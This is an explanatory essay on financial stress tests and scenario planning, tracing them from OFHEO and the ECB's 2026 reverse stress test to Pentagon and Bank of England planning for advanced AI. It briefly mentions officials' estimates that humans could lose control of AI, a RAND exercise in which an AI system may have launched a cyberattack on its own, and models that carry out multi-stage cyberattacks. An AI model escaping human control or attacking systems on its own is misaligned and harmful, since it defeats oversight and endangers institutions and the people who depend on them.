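Frame and colleagues reran the test and showed how much each correction would have changed the result, but they did not calculate what percentage of the failure each problem caused. The table gives the capital the companies would have needed for each $100 of mortgages, compared with a legal minimum of $0.45, and the date when the test would first have required more than that minimum.

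| Loss model | Capital needed at the takeover, OFHEO's prices | First above the minimum, OFHEO's prices | First above the minimum, actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | $0.51 | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter | $1.70 | fourth quarter of 2007 | almost a year earlier |
| Updated, with more variables | $3.70 | late 2007 | by the third quarter of 2006 |

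Either correction alone would have brought the warning forward by about nine months. Making both, and adding information such as local unemployment, would have given about two years. OFHEO could have updated its model from data it already had, but nobody in 2006 knew the path that house prices would take. Frame and colleagues therefore do not blame the agency for failing to assume a national fall without precedent in the records, but they do criticise the assumption that prices would rise at first. They also note that a scenario bad enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth.

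A third weakness would have remained even with a perfect model, because the test covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. In 2002 Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because predicting them would be speculative. Without those loans, the test showed almost no losses until the housing market turned, and then the capital requirement would have risen very steeply. The companies would have had to raise a great deal of money or cut lending in the middle of a slump.

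OFHEO had legal and political reasons for leaving the model alone. The law required it to describe the test fully enough for anyone to reproduce the result, so it published every equation and parameter, and any change meant amending a regulation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could therefore predict exactly what the test would require, and had little reason to worry about risks the model left out. They also spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and after it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 came with a condition that its director be replaced. Unlike the British air planners who assumed fifty casualties per ton of bombs, OFHEO's staff knew where their figures came from, but changing them would have meant a fight with companies that had more support in Congress than the agency did.

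### The 2009 test and its successors

In February 2009, with the banking system close to collapse, the Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banking companies. Supervisors built it in a few weeks from the companies' current loan records. They estimated that a deeper recession would cause losses of about $600 billion over two years, and in May they published results for each company. Ten companies needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. The Treasury offered capital to any company that could not raise it from investors, but nearly all of the ten met their targets without it.

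The scenario was not especially harsh. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%. Investors believed the results mainly because they could see the loss estimates for each company and because the government had promised to cover any capital shortfall. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks with no common fund to cover shortfalls, and found that seven needed a total of €3.5 billion more capital. The main Irish banks passed, but four months later the Irish government asked for an international rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks.

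The success of the 2009 test persuaded the Federal Reserve to test the largest banks every year. Their main capital ratio rose from about 5.5% in early 2009 to more than 12% by 2017, so they could absorb far larger losses. New international rules also raised capital requirements in this period, so the tests were only one cause. The economists Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that the tested banks had also cut lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. Cutting this lending makes a bank safer, but some of the risk probably moved to lenders that are not stress-tested.

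The tests have also become easier to predict. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala of Columbia University found that a bank's projected losses in one year's test were very highly correlated with those in the next. In February 2026 the Systemic Risk Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, published an essay making a similar complaint about Britain, using the Bank of England's 2021 test as its example. The essay argues that modelling assumptions and institutional incentives favour reassuring results, and that a test is more like a certificate than an analysis when everyone expects its outcome.

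Silicon Valley Bank is an example of what a predictable stress test can miss. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, and it failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. It had grown so fast that it was not due for its first supervisory stress test until 2024. But an earlier test might not have helped, since the severe scenario for 2022 had short-term interest rates close to zero.

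Publishing more about the models could make this worse. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment, after banks sued it over the secrecy of the process. Banks have a reasonable claim to know how the government sets their capital requirements, and outsiders may find mistakes. But the change would move the Fed closer to OFHEO's position. In a second article, the Systemic Risk Centre recommends using several scenarios and having banks and supervisors build separate models. It also warns that disclosure can go too far because banks respond to it strategically.

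### Starting from the loss

In a reverse stress test, the tester starts with a given loss and asks which events could cause it. The bank in the example above lost three percentage points of its capital ratio in a recession. It could also lose them if company defaults were half as common and low interest rates cut its income to $0.3 billion, because losses of $2.4 billion minus that income again come to $2.1 billion. The bank would miss this second possibility if it tested only recessions.

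The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026, having announced it on 12 December 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test*, 2025). It told 110 of the banks it supervises to assume that a geopolitical shock had reduced their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points, and left them to work out what the shock might be. The final report, *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB, 2026), explains that banking systems which lost capital in a single year over the past two decades typically lost about 2.25 to 2.5 points. The banks could assume that interest rates would change, but not that governments would help beyond what they had already approved.

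At the end of February, less than three months after the announcement, war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. About a quarter of the banks had named a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the strait. Banks had more often named an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disputes between China and the United States, or tension over Taiwan.

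Risk.net's *Crisis?* (2026) reports that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. KPMG's *2026 ECB geopolitical stress test results* (2026) is more favourable to the banks. It points out that most had settled their scenarios before the fighting began, that their attention to energy prices looked prescient, and that picking the right event was not the test's main purpose. The ECB likewise says it asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one.

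This is a fair defence, similar to the one British regulators gave for their 2004 exercise. Banks that had tested a disruption of energy supplies from any cause had done most of the useful work, while those that had tested only tariffs had probably looked at the wrong customers, since energy disruptions hurt borrowers in many industries.

Oil specialists had thought about the Strait of Hormuz for much longer. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* (2026) describes two large exercises on oil disruption, in 2007 and 2022, whose organisers considered a complete closure but did not model it, because it seemed either too unlikely or too big to do much about. That omission is harder to justify in an exercise that starts from a large loss and works backwards to its possible causes, because the size of an event becomes a reason to include it.

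The ECB learned more from how the banks did the work than from the events they chose:

- Many banks planned the same remedies. To recover, 59% would cut or suspend dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, and 40% would sell loans or other assets. Each remedy looked plausible alone, but if dozens of banks sell at once the price falls. Some banks also expected to raise capital in the middle of the crisis.
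- Several banks projected hardly any strain on their cash despite the large fall in capital. The typical bank started with 186% of the liquid assets that the rules require and ended the year with 163%. In past crises depositors and lenders tended to leave banks that were losing capital.
- Some banks assumed that they would go on growing through the crisis.
- Some needed shocks well outside historical experience to reach the target. That could mean that a bank is unusually safe, or that its model hardly reacts to bad news, as OFHEO's did.

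Banks cannot fail a reverse stress test in the ordinary sense, because the loss is set in advance. The ECB told every bank to model a loss of at least three percentage points of its capital ratio. Supervisors can only criticise a bank's reasoning, though the ECB says that serious deficiencies may affect the bank's individual capital requirement through its governance assessment. An academic quoted in Central Banking's *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price* also objects that only a market could determine what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and no such market exists. Without a price or a probability, a bank cannot tell how much to spend on avoiding the losses it has described.

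### Scenarios at Shell and in defence

Defence planners developed the modern use of scenarios. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote the 1967 list of likely innovations, wrote detailed stories at the RAND Corporation about how a nuclear war might start and what each side would do next. The oil company Shell borrowed the method and made it famous.

In the 1960s Shell relied on computer forecasts, which assumed that demand for oil would keep growing and that producers would meet it cheaply. Its planners in London, led by Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, began to study what the producing governments wanted. Some of them, such as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, had vast reserves and small populations and already earned about as much as they could spend. They would gain more by leaving oil in the ground than by selling it quickly. Western contracts with the producers were also due for renegotiation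 by 1975.

Wack separated what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. He gave the example of a monsoon in the upper Ganges, after which anyone can predict that the river will flood downstream within days. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's managing directors several futures in which the price of oil jumped. They also showed them the "miracles," as Wack called them, that the old forecast required. Companies would have to find enormous new fields outside the main producing countries, those countries would have to keep pumping against their own interest, and no war or accident could use up the small spare capacity.

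In October 1973 Arab producers cut oil supplies during their war with Israel, and within about three months the official price roughly quadrupled. Shell moved its spending from new refineries to equipment that got more valuable fuels out of each barrel. Wack wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that Shell had done this earlier than its rivals, but he admitted that the scenarios had changed behaviour in only a minority of the places where Shell made its important decisions.

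It is hard to say how much the scenarios helped. Shell became one of the strongest oil companies, but its story is often told because it went well, and few people write about scenarios that changed nothing. In a broader study, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) rated how well a sample of European companies prepared for the future in 2008 and looked at their results in 2015. The best prepared were 33% more profitable than average. That is encouraging, but well-managed companies probably do more planning of every kind, and the rating covered much more than scenarios.

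In defence, the clearest success came in July 1990. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces for the Middle East, thought the old scenario of a Soviet invasion of Iran was out of date and had his staff rehearse an attack by Iraq on its southern neighbours. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, days after the exercise. Schwarzkopf recalled that real intelligence reports looked so much like the invented ones that his staff had to label them carefully. The exercise gave his headquarters a draft plan that listed the forces it would need. The headquarters did not have a detailed schedule for transporting them, so the staff had to improvise much of the movement of half a million troops.

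Defence ministries also use scenarios to decide how large their forces should be, with a worse record. In 1993 the Pentagon sized American forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, such as a new Iraqi invasion and a North Korean attack. Planners meant these as examples, but they soon became the standard for judging any proposal, and a service could defend a weapon by showing that it helped in one of the two wars. After 2003 the US Army had to occupy Iraq for years, a different task from fighting either war. Analysts at RAND, notably Paul Davis, had already argued for testing forces against many variations of a war instead of one agreed version.

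### Experiments on scenarios

Experiments can show how scenarios affect people's judgement, but not whether the resulting decisions turn out well. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, published some of the first in 1993. He asked business students to estimate an uncertain quantity, such as a company's future sales, by giving a range wide enough that they were confident of being right. People usually make such ranges far too narrow. After the students worked through several scenarios, their ranges grew wider, as planners hope. When the scenarios were too extreme to be believable, however, the ranges shrank, so rejecting a scenario seems to make people surer of what they thought before.

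Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied a different error, framing bias, in which people choose differently when someone describes the same facts as a loss instead of a gain. They gave 252 graduate students in management a strategic decision to make. Students who went through a full scenario process were less affected by the wording and did better on the researchers' measure of decision quality. But the case was invented, so there was no real outcome to check their decisions against.

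In experiments by Phadnis and colleagues (2015), specialists judged long-range investments in transport facilities before and after working with scenarios. Their opinion of an investment rose if it would be useful in the scenario they had just read and fell if it would not, so scenarios did not simply make them less confident. After using several different scenarios, they leaned more towards investments that could be adapted later. These findings are useful to planners, but they also show a risk, because whoever writes a single scenario can largely decide which investment the experts will like.

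Scenarios are much less useful for estimating how likely something is. A detailed story is easier to imagine than a bare category, and people treat what they can imagine as more probable. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

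Philip Tetlock found the same tendency in experts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how he asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of different futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. The futures covered every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts had imagined in detail how each future might come about and split it into more specific versions, their probabilities added up to well over one. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes had made the better forecasts in his other studies, but here their readiness to see how almost anything could happen led them to assign too much probability in total.

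Suppose a planner starts with a 60% chance that a country stays united, 25% that it splits and 15% that it forms a looser union. After a day of writing stories about each outcome, the planner feels that the chances are 60%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 gives 43%, 32% and 25%. These add up to 100%, but the chance that the country stays united has fallen by 17 points although the planner has learned nothing new. Forecasters can avoid most of this distortion by writing down their probabilities before anyone starts on the stories.

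## How defence departments are planning for advanced AI

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, the US Congress told the Defense Department to plan for AI systems more capable than any that then existed, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress did not define AGI, which IBM, quoted in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, describes as a hypothetical stage at which AI can match or exceed human ability at any task.

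### The AI Futures Steering Committee

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. A bill Senator Rounds (2025) introduced in July had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. By law, its chairs are the deputy secretary, who is the department's second-ranking civilian, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who is the country's second-ranking military officer. The act names thirteen members by office, including the second-in-command of each service, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer.

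Congress directed the committee to forecast where AI models and the technologies behind them are heading, assess rivals' progress towards AGI, and work out how advanced AI would affect commanders. The committee must also write a policy for adopting such systems, covering how people could override them, and propose defences against an enemy that has them. It must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary must publish its findings, apart from any classified annex, by 31 January 2027. The provision expires at the end of 2027.

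Nobody outside the department seems to know whether the committee met its first deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (*The NDAA*, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had held a meeting. They do not think this is necessarily a cause for concern, because the department does not have to announce either one. The first thing the law requires it to publish is the January report.

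They worry more about the committee's design. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and depending on when it started, it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members already have demanding jobs, so they may leave the work to subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle disagreements. The Killian panel, by comparison, held 307 meetings in twenty weeks. Similar committees have helped the Pentagon with software and autonomous systems, but only when a senior member pushed the work along.

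Some members of Congress have tried to press the Pentagon on its planning for advanced AI. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee (Office of Senator Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). One question was whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress would speed up sharply and give one country a lasting lead. Another was how well the United States could detect a secret Chinese project from its use of power, cooling equipment and chips.

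The department has moved much faster on drones, which had already proved effective in Ukraine. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later the officials creating it issued a one-page memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They gave themselves until 7 January to send the president a nominee for commander and until 1 October 2027 to reach an initial operating capability. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The project has a chief executive who took leave from another post to run it, and three milestones due within six weeks of the memo. By contrast, Congress gave the steering committee no full-time leader and set deadlines only for its creation and its report.

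### A task force and a new name

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of civilian officials, on 4 October 2026. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the task force, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose post also gives him a seat on the steering committee.

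At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, in biosecurity and in keeping models under control (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It also told Michael to set up a way of reporting incidents. The Force told AI companies to report their incidents, and its 120 days run out in February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By mid-November its members were discussing how to get critical industries to report cyberattacks that use AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The law that underpins sharing such information was due to expire in December.

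The Force resembles the expert panels of the 1950s more than the steering committee does, because a president asked for it and it reports to him. Incident reports could also serve as triggers, rather than only as records of what went wrong, if officials decided beforehand what response each kind of incident should prompt.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies. The office has a new logo and web address. Its existing programmes and contracts continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*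 (2026).

Apart from the new name, the main change is that less information about the office is public. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only its director and his deputy. An anonymous source said the officer in charge of Maven, the department's main AI system for command and intelligence, had left that post and several other senior roles were unfilled. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running Maven.

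The renaming also makes planning documents harder to write. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human ability. Officials now have to use the word for a document-sorting program, so they need another term for the systems the steering committee is supposed to study.

### Exercises on very capable AI

RAND based its AGI exercises on "The Day After", a format it had used for nuclear and cyber crises in the 1990s. Players respond to a crisis, then to its consequences, and finally return to the present to decide what the government should have done to prepare. In the AGI series, they play the president's senior national security advisers. In one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", they face a large cyberattack without knowing whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. Defenders in the 1997 Eligible Receiver exercise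 also had difficulty identifying their attacker. The RAND players' choices depended largely on whom they blamed.

In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In 2024 its facilitators reviewed 43 games and found that races to build the most capable AI were destabilising, that teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal because teams could steal one another's work. These findings are the organisers' impressions, and the game's rules partly produce them, since the designers decide how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is. The interwar US Navy had the same problem with its figures for aircraft, but it could correct them with reports from the fleet. Designers of AI games can update the technical figures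 as new models appear, but they have no equivalent of a fleet exercise to show how governments would behave.

It is hard to point to a government decision that followed from either series. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a more modest exercise, in which more than fifty specialists from government and industry responded to an invented security incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise, the agency published a guide in January 2025 to how companies and government agencies should share information about such incidents. The guide is voluntary and deals with weaknesses in present-day systems, so it would be of limited use in RAND's scenarios.

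Congress has required some exercises, though not on AGI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Pentagon must hold tabletop exercises on who should command cyber operations and may not abolish certain red teams without first giving Congress a certification.

In June 2026, Congressman Harrigan proposed an amendment to the next defence act that would go further (Harrigan 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). It would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative to run classified and unclassified war games. The initiative would have to write response plans for the crises in those games, including how to work with AI companies and the owners of large computing clusters, and list the legal powers and staff the department lacks. Such a list is most useful if someone then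 fills the gaps, which British officials did not do in time after their 2004 banking exercise.

Tom Spahr, an American army officer, made an earlier case for such games in an essay for the Army War College's War Room, apparently from about 2019. He wanted the armed forces to include in their war games AI that did not yet exist but that experts had good evidence to expect, such as a command system that weighs hundreds of courses of action. The results could then help persuade Congress to fund the technology. He also warned that the Navy's interwar games had overstated the battleship's value because senior officers believed in it, so the people who write the rules need to examine their own preferences.

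### What a two-year delay costs

The steering committee will report thirteen months after Congress asked for it, and any spending it recommends will take longer. AI can improve a lot in that time. The most common measure of its progress comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled about every 131 days (a little over four months) among models released since 2023. Its earlier estimate, covering models since 2019, was a doubling about every seven months.

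If a budget decision takes two years to produce a capability, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, those tasks would be 64 times as long by delivery. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, they would be about 48 times as long. By April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. At METR's pace, it would complete 143-hour tasks, or about three and a half working weeks, at the same success rate by April 2028. The table applies the same calculation to other delays. It includes a three-month doubling time because forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress.

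| Delay | Example | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 131 days | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Pentagon target for adopting a newly released model | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 180 days | Pilot project | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | Autonomous Warfare Command | 3.3 times | 7 times | 16 times |
| 13 months | Steering committee's report | 3.8 times | 9 times | 22 times |
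| 2 years | Budget decision | 11 times | 48 times | 256 times |

These are extrapolations, and the trend could speed up or slow down. METR's figures for the best models are also very uncertain because it has few tasks long enough to test them. A 48-fold increase in task length would not make AI 48 times as useful to an army, because an army's problems often lie in supply, permission or data quality. But even at the slowest rate, task length would grow eleven-fold between the decision and the delivery.

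### Triggers, flexible money and short experiments

Some planners would respond by fixing a trigger for starting work, but with a long lead time the trigger has to come very early. Suppose a department wants defences ready before AI can do a month of a skilled hacker's work, about 160 hours. If the defences take two years to build, the department must start when AI can handle tasks of about 3.4 hours, a level AI had nearly reached by April 2026 on the stricter 80% measure. If they take six months, it can wait until AI can handle tasks of about 60 hours. Shortening the lead time gives the department much more evidence before it has to commit.

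No government seems to have published a trigger of this kind. Harrigan's amendment comes closest. It would have the department define tiers of AGI by what a system could do, such as carrying out cyberattacks or improving other AI systems, and use those tiers to guide intelligence collection and purchasing. The tiers would become triggers only if each were tied to an action.

More flexible funding would shorten the delay in buying new technology. The Pentagon starts to build a budget about two years before it can spend the money, and Congress then ties most of the funds to specific programmes. In 2024 a commission on budget reform recommended letting the department move money between programmes more freely and carry a small share of its operating funds over into the next year. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 set out to spend at least a tenth of the equipment budget on novel technologies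 each year and to sign contracts for fast-moving commercial products within three months, compared with two years for major platforms. Legislators have good reason to be wary of this flexibility, because they rely on fixed budget lines to find out what a department is doing.

Short experiments produce evidence before the AI model being tested goes out of date. The Pentagon's AI office has placed technical specialists in operational units for a 180-day pilot to build AI into the units' daily work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*. Congress also told the department to create "sandboxes", isolated computer systems where staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Basumallik and colleagues note that the law gives little detail on how a successful experiment should move from the sandbox into use.

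The department can also avoid committing to one model. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. In June, four months after the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly clashed over contract terms, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to buy advanced models from several suppliers faster.

Staff can replace an AI model in weeks if they designed the system around it well, but changing their training, the rules on who may approve a strike or the power supply of a secure data centre takes much longer. Andrew Marshall argued that a revolution in warfare depends on new ways of operating and new organisations, which suggests that these slower changes will matter more.

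### Present systems or future ones

Many officials would prefer to concentrate on the AI that already works. Hegseth told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and pointed to AI's value in uses such as choosing targets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. When Congress was considering the steering committee, Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* asked whether it would divert attention from practical capabilities that matter now. This objection is serious because AGI has no agreed definition, experts have repeatedly revised their forecasts of it, and a detailed plan written in 2026 could be obsolete before anyone carried it out. Units also learn things from using today's tools that no committee could tell them. The US Navy learned as much about carriers from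 the small *Langley* as from war games with imaginary fleets.

Supporters of planning reply that rivals are preparing too. Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon, argues in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that China wants AI dominance as the basis of a new international order. He recalls that a popular book on machine learning was visible behind Xi Jinping during a New Year's speech in 2018, but this is weak evidence of a national strategy. A better reply is that the planning Congress required could hardly distract anyone, since it amounts to a few meetings a year without staff or money.

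In 2026, fielding AI seems to have crowded out planning for it. "Speed wins," Hegseth wrote in the January strategy, which treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Senators complained in March that the strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to government auditors cited by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. In a survey of current and former officials, nearly half of whom had served in the Defense Department, dozens put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a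 10% chance*.

The objection to planning is strongest against plans that depend on a date for AGI. It hardly applies to preparations that would also help with today's systems, such as a list of where the department uses AI, a rehearsed procedure for switching it off, and staff who can still do the work by hand.

Congress did order something like the first of these, but on a slow schedule. Another section of the act gives a team until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to the major ones. If METR's trend holds, the length of tasks AI can complete will have grown about 48-fold between the law's passage and the January 2028 deadline. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used solely for research or testing, so the department's most capable model could go unassessed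 if only a small team used it.

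## How central banks and financial regulators are planning for advanced AI

In April 2025, eight months before Congress told the Pentagon to plan for AGI, the Bank of England published an analysis by its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee described four ways AI could threaten that system. Banks and insurers might rely on AI for decisions such as whom to lend to, and many might make the same mistake at once. Traders might use AI models that react to news in the same way, and all sell together. Many firms might depend on a few AI suppliers, so that one supplier's failure would disrupt them all. Attackers might also use AI to break into banks.

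### The charge of waiting to see

The House of Commons Treasury Committee was not satisfied with this analysis, and in January 2026 it accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach. It called on the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, to run stress tests designed for AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, so that regulators could oversee them directly. The Treasury had held this power for over a year without using it.

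Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She listed the Bank's surveys, round tables, guidance on managing models, and work with other regulators. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two scenarios of cyber attacks using AI. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was analysing scenarios of AI's effects on the economy and markets, and adding AI to its cyber tests.

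The letter gave no date for any of these tests, and most of the work it listed was discussion, guidance or monitoring. The committee was therefore right to criticize the Bank's testing, though its criticism of the Bank's analysis was unfair. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* makes a similar complaint in its title.

The committee published the replies on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* quotes Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, citing Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

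An AI shock could be a cyber attack, a fall in the prices of AI companies' shares and bonds, or the rapid displacement of workers and firms. Each would affect banks in a different way. The Bank has prepared most for cyber attacks and least for displacement.

### Displaced workers and firms

In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* reported that the Bank of England would war-game an AI shock that destroyed large numbers of jobs and businesses, and would consider adding the results to its bank stress tests. Such a shock would hurt banks because people who lost their jobs would fall behind on their mortgages and companies that lost their customers to AI would stop repaying their debts.

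Banks already test themselves against high unemployment, but AI might put different people out of work than a recession does. Suppose a bank has lent $60 billion to home buyers, and 4% of workers lose their jobs. In an ordinary recession, many of those workers rent, and together they might owe 2% of the bank's mortgage debt. If half of those loans default and the bank loses 40% of each, it loses $0.24 billion. If AI displaces well-paid office workers instead, the same number of people might owe 8% of the debt, and the bank loses $0.96 billion. A loss model based only on the unemployment rate would predict the same loss in both cases. It would also rest on the assumption that most people soon find similar work, as they do after a recession. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made a comparable mistake with its outdated loss model.

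Investors have already reacted to the possibility that AI will displace firms. Early in 2026, new AI models set off a fall in software companies' shares. Investors also asked for their money back from several private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders with many software borrowers, and some funds limited withdrawals. Banks lend to such funds, so they would bear some of the losses if many of the borrowers failed.

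The Bank of England left the labour market out of its analysis of AI in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) and promised further work on it. In October, AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but officials had not made a decision, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The omission is partly understandable, because AI has had little effect on total employment so far. But a test could assume a given number of job losses in given occupations, without having to predict them, and show which banks had lent most to those workers and their employers.

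### A fall in AI share prices

The Bank has published figures for a fall in AI share prices. In the July scenario, investors decide they have overestimated AI's productivity and profits. American shares fall 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest companies pay over governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of that coming from the higher cost of borrowing and about 36% from lower share prices. British banks suffer mainly because their customers are poorer and pay more to borrow.

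The fall in shares is severe. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, so if the rest of the index fell by 20%, AI shares would have to fall by 70% for the whole index to fall by 45%. But Bank staff concluded that the damage to the economy was within the range of the 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which British banks had passed.

That comparison is reassuring about an ordinary recession that starts with AI, but it is less informative about losses on loans to AI companies, which past tests had little reason to cover. These loans are growing quickly. In December 2025 analysts expected the five largest technology companies building AI infrastructure to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, and by July they expected more than $1 trillion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's November estimate that AI-related bond sales by such companies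 would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. A bank that estimated its exposure at the start of the year would need to update that estimate.

The scenario also assumed that the markets for British and American government bonds kept working, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if they had not. Many hedge funds buy both shares and government bonds with borrowed money. If they lost heavily on AI shares, they might sell bonds to repay their lenders, which would push up interest rates across the economy. The Bank's analysts know this risk well, and including it would have made the test more demanding.

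The Bank's current system-wide exercise, which will finish in 2027, covers some of these reactions. The Bank is asking banks, investors and asset managers how they would respond to a deep recession that spreads through private markets. Such tests can reveal when everyone plans to sell the same assets, as the ECB found that banks did in its reverse stress test. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has said of the stock market that "everybody's priced to be a winner", and the exercise includes a fall in AI valuations. It also assumes that AI's development slows, so it cannot show what would happen if AI improved faster than expected and displaced many borrowers, and a bank that is safe in one case could be badly exposed in the other.

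AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could worsen a fall in prices. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank was concerned in November that agents at different institutions might respond to similar information at the same time. With the BIS, the Bank is running Project Logos, in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project can show when such agents all sell at once, though real traders may train and restrict their agents differently.

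AI agents do little trading at present. In the Bank of England's fourth survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 80% of firms used AI agents but only 2% gave them much autonomy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year. If firms' expectations hold, the Bank has time to finish its simulations before it needs the results.

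### Cyber attacks after Mythos

Mythos made the cyber threat urgent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the latest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under eleven minutes to solve a problem that took a human expert about twelve hours. No defenders tried to stop the attacks in these tests, so the results do not show that the models could reliably break into a well-protected bank.

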